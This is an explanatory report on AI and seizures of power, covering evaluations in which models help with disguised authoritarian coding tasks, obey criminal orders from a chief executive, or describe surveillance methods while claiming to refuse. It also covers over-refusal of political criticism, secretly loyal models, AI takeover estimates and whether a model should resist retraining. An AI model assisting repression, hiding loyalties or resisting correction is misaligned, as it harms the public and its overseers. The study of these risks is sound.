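The best models refuse openly authoritarian requests but often help when the purpose is less obvious. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 requests, such as designing a surveillance system to repress dissent or rigging an AI model to hide safety problems from inspectors. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from plain instructions to coding tasks inside software with an authoritarian purpose.

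Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. In the coding tasks, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social-credit database, and Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that identified critics of the company and gave them worse answers. AI judges scored the models' answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of their scores against human ratings.

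The coding result matters most for a coup, because a plotter doesn't have to describe the whole plan to the AI. A plotter can also divide the work among people, but a programmer who spends months on a system for tracking dissidents will probably work out what it is for. A model asked to write one function at a time may not, even if it would refuse the project as a whole.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests that would shift power but mentioned no illegal or harmful means. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user gained power and nobody lost any, 14.5% of those in which somebody else lost power, and 23.6% of those in which the user took power from somebody else. For requests of this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it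 was a whole society.

The rise in refusals seems to be a response to how much power is at stake, since the researchers found no such rise for a set of sensitive requests that shifted no power. The models still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a party that wins an election also takes power from others, and the requests didn't specify a method that a model could object to. The differences between models are harder to excuse. Average refusal rates on power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so a user refused by one model can try another.

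A plotter who runs a company or a government would also give orders as the boss. According to gentic.news, researchers at McGill University tested 16 models ten times each with criminal instructions from a chief executive. Twelve models followed the instructions at least half the time, including seven that did so every time. The other four always refused, and one of them, GPT-5.2, also tried to alert the emergency services.

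Whoever deploys a model can also change its behaviour with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian prompt made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian views. That test measured opinions and advice, so it doesn't show that the models would carry out a repressive order.

A model can say it refuses a request and still provide harmful information. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 44.4% of 18 requests involving disinformation or censorship, though 18 requests are too few for a precise rate. In one case it declined to help suppress dissidents, then explained how a surveillance system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify protest organisers. Testers therefore have to read the whole reply to judge whether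 the model refused.

Refusals can also protect rulers. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about online content, asked ten models to write material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. A model that refuses anything politically sensitive may therefore hinder a dictator's opponents more than it hinders the dictator.

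Newer models may do better on Hall's test. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic had begun using the test to train and evaluate its models, and that scores had improved. But once a company trains on a test, a better score is weaker evidence about new situations, so Hall wants to keep future scenarios secret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 had.

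These tests all measure what ordinary users can get from models with safeguards in place. Anthropic's staff also have a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks those safeguards. Hall accepts that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's refusals, and thinks the restraints on such people have to come from outside the model.

### When nobody is sure what the law is

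In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gives the order. They are especially worried about governments using "AI henchmen", their term for agents that would break the law for their owners.

Having an AI refuse illegal orders works well if a president orders it to shoot peaceful protesters. It works less well if the president declares an emergency after a cyberattack and orders the AI to postpone an election, citing a statute that no court has interpreted. Lawyers disagree about whether the order is valid. The AI has to choose whether to comply before a court can rule, and doing nothing might also decide the outcome.

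One way to handle the uncertainty is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the chance that the order is illegal, L the harm from obeying an illegal order and R the harm from refusing a legal one. The AI should refuse when qL is greater than (1 − q)R, which means when

q > R / (L + R).

Suppose an AI is ordered to arrest opposition legislators, and obeying wrongly would be ten times as harmful as refusing wrongly. The AI should refuse if there is more than a 9% chance that the order is illegal. If it is ordered to shoot down an incoming missile, and refusing wrongly would be ten times as harmful as obeying wrongly, it should obey unless that chance is above 91%. So if each order had a 30% chance of being illegal, the AI should refuse to arrest the legislators but should shoot down the missile.

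The formula doesn't include a rule for who sets L and R. A president would argue that refusal is disastrous in every emergency, and a civil liberties group would argue the opposite. A safer design might have the AI obey disputed orders that a court could undo, but refuse those that are hard to reverse, such as dissolving a legislature, until a court has ruled. But the military would want exceptions for urgent threats, and a plotter could try to fit an order into one of them.

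Automation also makes each legal judgment matter more. Ten thousand human officials would interpret a disputed order in different ways, and some would refuse or delay, whereas copies of one model doing the same jobs would mostly interpret it the same way. If the model is wrong, the whole government either carries out an illegal order without resistance or ignores a legal one.

Law-following AI also does little to stop a leader who changes the law first, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary. Askell and Carlsmith anticipate this, and want Claude to support checks and balances even when the law doesn't require them. That would cover Orbán's methods, but a private company's model would have to judge whether an elected government's lawful reforms are acceptable, and many people who fear dictatorship would object to that too.

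### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the best real test of whether an AI developer can refuse a state. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

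In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Hall recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

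The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument is a serious one for anyone worried about secret loyalties, because a company that can train a model to refuse one kind of order can also train it to refuse others, or to obey the chief executive. The head of Anthropic, unlike a president, can't be voted out by the public. An update in the middle of a war could also change how the model behaves.

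But stating limits before a sale is different from keeping a hidden way to interfere afterwards. Anthropic told the Pentagon what it wouldn't allow, and the Pentagon could have bought something else. To guard against interference, the military could inspect the model, control when updates take effect and run it on its own computers, all without requiring the supplier to accept every use. The government's argument is therefore a better reason to control updates than to demand a model without restrictions.

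The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. Just as the talks collapsed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified military networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, in line with existing law and policy. Such limits are only as strong as that law and policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons.

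Anthropic survived the designation and kept its limits, so a large company can refuse a government and stay in business. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might not have taken the risk.

### One supplier or several?

Forethought advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers. This protects well against a coup by the head of one AI company, who would have to corrupt all the suppliers. Whether it protects against a coup by a head of state depends on how the government uses the suppliers.

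Suppose three suppliers each provide a model with an independent 80% chance of refusing an illegal order. If the president can pick any of the three, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With a single supplier, it is 20%. If all three models have to agree before the order is carried out, the chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

Having several AI suppliers can make an executive coup easier if the president can choose whichever one's model will comply. Requiring the models to agree makes a coup much harder, but a legitimate order would then be blocked if any one model wrongly refused it. A government could accept that risk for rare and drastic actions, such as using force inside the country, and let a single model handle everything else.

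The models' refusals may not be independent either, because companies use similar training methods and data. In Hall's coding tasks, models from all five companies failed together. A plotter might also use a freely available model and train the refusals out of it.

### Promises and bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and about 20 AI executives and investors signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) describes it critically in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The commitment encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg explained that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking the commitment.

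Such an audit might catch careless security, which seems to be its main purpose, but it would do very little against a chief executive who wanted to misuse the company's AI. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who would read the auditor's report.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for stronger oversight by 4 December, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

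Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A check at release wouldn't be enough to stop a chief executive who never meant to release the model. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice the misuse, especially if they could see who was using the most capable systems and for what. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give companies a reason to prevent accidents, but a secretly loyal model that helped its maker seize power would be acting as its maker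 intended.

All three bills would restrain a company better than they would restrain a president. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary and could use the power to block models against a company that refused to cooperate, which is a realistic worry after the Anthropic dispute. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the regulator's head a fixed term, requiring the regulator to report to both parties in Congress, and letting companies appeal to a court.

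The table shows who could remove each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Could a company head remove it? | Could a president remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for model behaviour, and trained refusals | Yes, by rewriting the rules, retraining the model or using a version without safeguards | Not directly, but they could pressure the company or use another model |
| Contract limits on government use | Yes, by agreeing to drop them | Often, by changing suppliers or the policy behind the limits |
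| The White House commitment | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes, since it has no legal force |
| A federal regulator, if Congress creates one | No | Partly, by replacing officials, though repeal would need Congress |
| State laws | No | Not alone |
| Agreement between several suppliers' models | No, unless one company takes over the others | Yes, unless a law requires it |

80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Forethought accepts that this risk is real, but replies that nobody can remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. This reply is fairly convincing about a leader who is tempted during a crisis, but one who has planned for years would have time to remove the safeguards one by one and could give a plausible reason each time.

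State laws do best in the table because neither leader controls them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report serious dangers. But a state can't inspect classified military systems, where a president's misuse would probably do the most harm.

### What secrecy and centralisation cost

Some measures that make AI safer in other ways would help someone trying to seize power. If fewer people can use a dangerous model, fewer can misuse or steal it. Anthropic therefore gives the public Claude Fable 5.1 and reserves Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Merging the leading projects could also reduce the risk of AI takeover by ending the race between them.

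But each of these steps also leaves fewer people able to notice or resist a plot. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The few officials in charge of a similar AI project could hide its most important capabilities from most of the legislature, and they would have both the best systems and a legal reason not to discuss them.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether this is a good trade. Suppose merging five projects would cut the risk of AI takeover from 6% to 4% but raise the risk of a human seizure of power from 1% to 4%. The combined risk would rise from 7% to 8%, assuming the two can't both happen. If the risk of a human seizure of power rose only to 2%, the combined risk would fall to 6%. People who disagree about centralisation may estimate these risks differently, or may think one outcome is much worse than the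 other.

Part of the conflict is avoidable, because most of what needs to stay secret would not help expose a coup. Publishing the rules a model follows, including whose orders come first, would help criminals much less than publishing its weights or a list of unpatched software flaws. Forethought wants AI projects to share information about their models' capabilities, rules and use of computing power. A secret project could show most of this to legislators and judges with security clearances.

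Deciding who should be able to change the model is harder. If Claude resisted retraining by anyone it suspected of plotting a coup, it would be harder for a usurper to corrupt, but also harder for engineers to correct if it had a dangerous fault. Askell and Carlsmith choose to keep the model correctable. They want Claude to refuse illegitimate orders, but not to undermine oversight by people with proper authority over it, even when it is confident that they are wrong. A chief executive with that authority could then retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Protection against this has to come from company procedures that require several people to approve such changes, at least some of whom the chief executive can't dismiss.

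### Grades for the premises

| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models help with illegitimate uses of power | Demonstrated for disguised requests, and for open ones with some models | All five models in Hall's test complied with almost all the coding tasks |
| Leaders can get around a model's refusals | Observed for access to models without safeguards, inferred for using them to seize power | Companies keep such versions during development |
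| AI obeys orders whose legality is disputed | Inferred | Legal judgment is uncertain, and copies of one model would mostly judge alike |
| A state can overcome a developer's refusal | Observed for punishing the developer and finding another supplier, assumed for obtaining AI without any limits | The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk, and OpenAI made an agreement that it said had limits |
| Public oversight fails to restrain a company head | Inferred | The White House commitment has no sanctions, but Congress is considering stronger rules |
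| Public oversight fails to restrain a president | Inferred | The proposed regulator would sit in the president's own administration, though courts and states would remain |
| Secrecy and centralisation make a seizure of power easier | Inferred | Fewer people could notice or resist, but cleared legislators and judges could replace some of them |

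## How likely do researchers think each scenario is, and what do the numbers rest on?

There are no past AI-enabled coups or AI takeovers to count, so every published probability for them is a judgment. Most estimates for a small group taking control lie between 2% and 23%. Estimates for AI takeover and extinction range from under 1% to over 50%. Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions.

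### Twenty-three per cent of what?

The most detailed estimate for human-led seizures comes from a November 2026 post in Forethought's newsletter by nonplus, a pseudonymous author. The post gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. That figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

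Heads of government play a part in more than half of the 23%. The two largest routes are an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company, and an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the government would probably notice the company's growing power and could intervene.

To get an overall probability, a reader has to supply the chance that both assumptions hold. With an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and a 60% chance that it is aligned if it arrives, the result is

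0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. The other 52% of futures, in which at least one assumption fails, aren't safe. A president could dismantle a democracy with much weaker AI, and misaligned AI could take over. The 23% covers neither.

The estimate also depends on the kind of alignment. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) draws a decision tree with one branch for AI that follows its operator's intentions and another for AI that follows an impersonal system of values. Power concentration appears only on the first branch, and only if there are a few superintelligent systems. Someone who expects developers to build the second kind should use a figure below 60% in the calculation, even if they are optimistic about alignment in general.

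The AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming only that humanity avoids an AI takeover. That assumption includes futures without superintelligence and futures in which misaligned AI tries to take over and fails, so the estimate may not be directly comparable to the 8% for company-led routes, even though 8% falls within that range.

We can compare the two estimates directly if we also guess that a misaligned superintelligence takes over half the time. With the 80% and 60% above, AI takeover then has a 16% chance, which leaves 84% of futures without one. The 8% applies only to the 48% of futures with aligned superintelligence, so it comes to 3.8% of all futures. If company-led seizures happen only with aligned superintelligence, they occur in 4.6% of the futures without an AI takeover. This is still within AI Futures' range, but much closer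 to the bottom than 8% was.

The estimates also cover different outcomes. AI Futures counts only a single chief executive and says the probability would be higher if it included a cabal, while the 23% estimate already allows for a group of up to 25 people. A chief executive who ruled for ten years before a revolt would have been a dictator, but would hardly have controlled humanity's future. A ruling party of 10,000 members that nobody could ever remove would probably meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, but it would be far too large to count toward the 23%.

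Tom Davidson gave a third figure, a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. At a constant yearly risk, that becomes about 23% over the 75 years to the end of the century, though a constant risk is a strange assumption for a technology changing this fast. The match with the other 23% is a coincidence. Davidson's figure doesn't assume that anyone solves alignment, and it would presumably include a coup in one country that didn't last.

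It may not be clear afterwards which scenario happened. In *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar reports a complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so the two kinds would be hard to tell apart at the time. If a chief executive used AI to seize a country and the AI later turned on them, the event could be counted both as a coup and as an AI takeover. Anyone who adds separate estimates for the two has to decide how to count such a case.

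### Takeover estimates and surveys

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for more than two decades, are far more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. This claim is also conditional, so a person could accept it and still think extinction unlikely if they expected governments to stop the technology or researchers to find better methods first.

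Bensinger and colleagues also quote two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. Hinton called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments, but in April 2024 he said the risk of "the existential threat" was actually more than 50%. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because the second has no time limit and may cover more than extinction.

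Surveys depend less on the views of a few prominent people. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Almost three-quarters thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. These answers measure concern and can't be converted into a probability. Some of the researchers may have been thinking of China's existing police cameras. Grace and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that a person or small group would seize power.

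The survey included questions on the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general. A different group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second case is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers about as much as the researchers' knowledge of AI did.

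Only about 15% of the people invited to take the survey did so, and they answered before AI agents could do much work on their own. The survey is now useful mainly as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

Forecasters with good track records have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting world events. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so these estimates don't cover a permanent global dictatorship or an AI takeover that left everyone alive.

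Both groups forecast AI progress poorly. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. When the institute checked the short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much long-term risk they expected, so the results don't show that the more worried forecasters understood AI better. In November 2025 the institute published the first results from a new panel of more than 300 experts, which was asked about topics such as electricity use and the share of working hours that involve AI. The answers will show who predicts AI well, but they won't give a probability of dictatorship.

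### Guesses multiplied by guesses

The ranges around the 23% are wide, and nonplus describes the figure as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can help by exposing a forgotten step and letting critics dispute one number at a time, but it doesn't create information that nobody had.

Splitting a forecast into parts can also introduce an error when the parts share a cause. Suppose a company head has to hide a secret loyalty in an AI, get it past the auditors and persuade the government to rely on the AI. Each step has a 50% chance if AI progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Someone who thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely would give each step a 30% chance on average, and multiplying the three together gives 2.7%. But the right answer is the average of 0.5³ and 0.1³, which is 6.3%, more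 than twice as high.

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula, because those factors matter differently on different paths to catastrophe. For example, AI with very little autonomy may be enough for a human plotter. They also warn that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems could govern a country. It applies less to estimates that give each step its own probability, since the estimator can be confident about the first step and doubtful about the last.

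Adding up a list of routes has the opposite weakness to multiplying steps, because the total can leave out routes that nobody has thought of. Few people are looking for such routes. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* names only three organisations working on the subject, Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI (the author's own group), along with some scattered work by individuals.

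So few people have made these estimates that agreement between them is weak evidence. AI Futures thanks Forethought's researchers and draws heavily on their report, so its estimate of 2% to 20% isn't an independent check on the numbers in Forethought's newsletter. People also tend to work on a risk because they already think it is large, so the published estimates are probably higher than a random sample of well-informed people would give.

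A low estimate from an AI expert may come from someone who has never considered the argument for a high one. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals favour gaining power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, perhaps because the arguments persuade people who hear them, or because only worried people go looking for them.

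The highest figure for human rule deserves the least weight. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a forum post, puts the probability of stable autocracy as the default result of the current trajectory at more than 50%. The post relies on a home-made simulation in which AI displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways and invites criticism of the model. A default result is also a weaker claim than a forecast, because people might change course.

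### When nothing like it has happened before

A sceptic could reply that no machine has ever helped anyone seize a country, so the sensible estimate is close to zero. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events that haven't happened yet. If all probabilities seemed equally likely at the start, and something has failed to happen in n years, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m years is

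m / (n + m + 1).

Counting all of the about 5,000 years that states have existed gives a 0.6% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, but that count includes millennia when nobody could have attempted one. Counting only the four years since ChatGPT's release gives 86%, which is absurdly high. The estimate depends on the starting date, and the historical record can't settle which date to use. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to give wide ranges, but it doesn't justify a confident estimate of 0.1%.

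Some decisions don't need a precise estimate of the risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. He had previously been more anxious about climate change. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

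That calculation gives the same figure whether the risk is 2% or 20%, as long as the work reduces it by a tenth of a percentage point. If mathematicians removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure would be about 820,000. Nobody can measure either reduction, so the calculation replaces uncertainty about the size of the danger with uncertainty about how much the work would help. It is still a good argument for having some people study the question, which is all Gowers uses it for, but it would not justify something costly and hard to reverse, such as merging all AI companies into one state project, because that could increase one risk while reducing another.

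### The inputs that matter most

Progress on alignment lowers the risk of an AI takeover but also helps humans plotting to seize power, so its effect on the total risk isn't obvious. The table uses the same 80% chance of superintelligence, the same 23%, and the same guess that a misaligned superintelligence has a 50% chance of taking over.

| Chance that superintelligence is aligned | Fewer than 25 people control the future | AI takeover | Either |
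|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 28% | 34% |
| 60% | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| 90% | 17% | 4% | 21% |

Better alignment makes a human seizure of power more likely here, but the combined risk still falls. It would rise only if the chance of misaligned AI taking over were lower than the chance of aligned AI ending up under a small group's control. For someone who thinks misaligned AI would take over just 10% of the time, progress on alignment alone would raise the combined risk.

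The speed of AI progress affects nearly everything else, including how far one project can get ahead and how long officials have to react. *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the speed of AI's self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in its author's forecasts and doubts that anyone else knows it either. An estimate with a narrow range is therefore hard to take seriously unless the forecaster states what speed it assumes.

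The estimate for company-led routes also depends heavily on how reliably governments would stop them. Suppose the 8% is based on governments stopping nine out of ten serious attempts. If they stop only eight, twice as many succeed and the estimate rises to 16%. The more reliable a safeguard seems, the more a small mistake about it changes the result. A government allied with the company wouldn't stop it, which helps explain why that alliance is one of the two largest routes.

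Finally, somebody has to want to seize power. The AI Futures story starts with a chief executive who does, but a real-world estimate has to include the chance that such a person gets the job. If ten people hold suitable positions over the relevant years and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to try, there is a 40% chance that at least one is willing. At 1% each, the chance is about 10%. Psychologists can't test presidents and chief executives for this willingness, and anyone planning a coup would lie about it.
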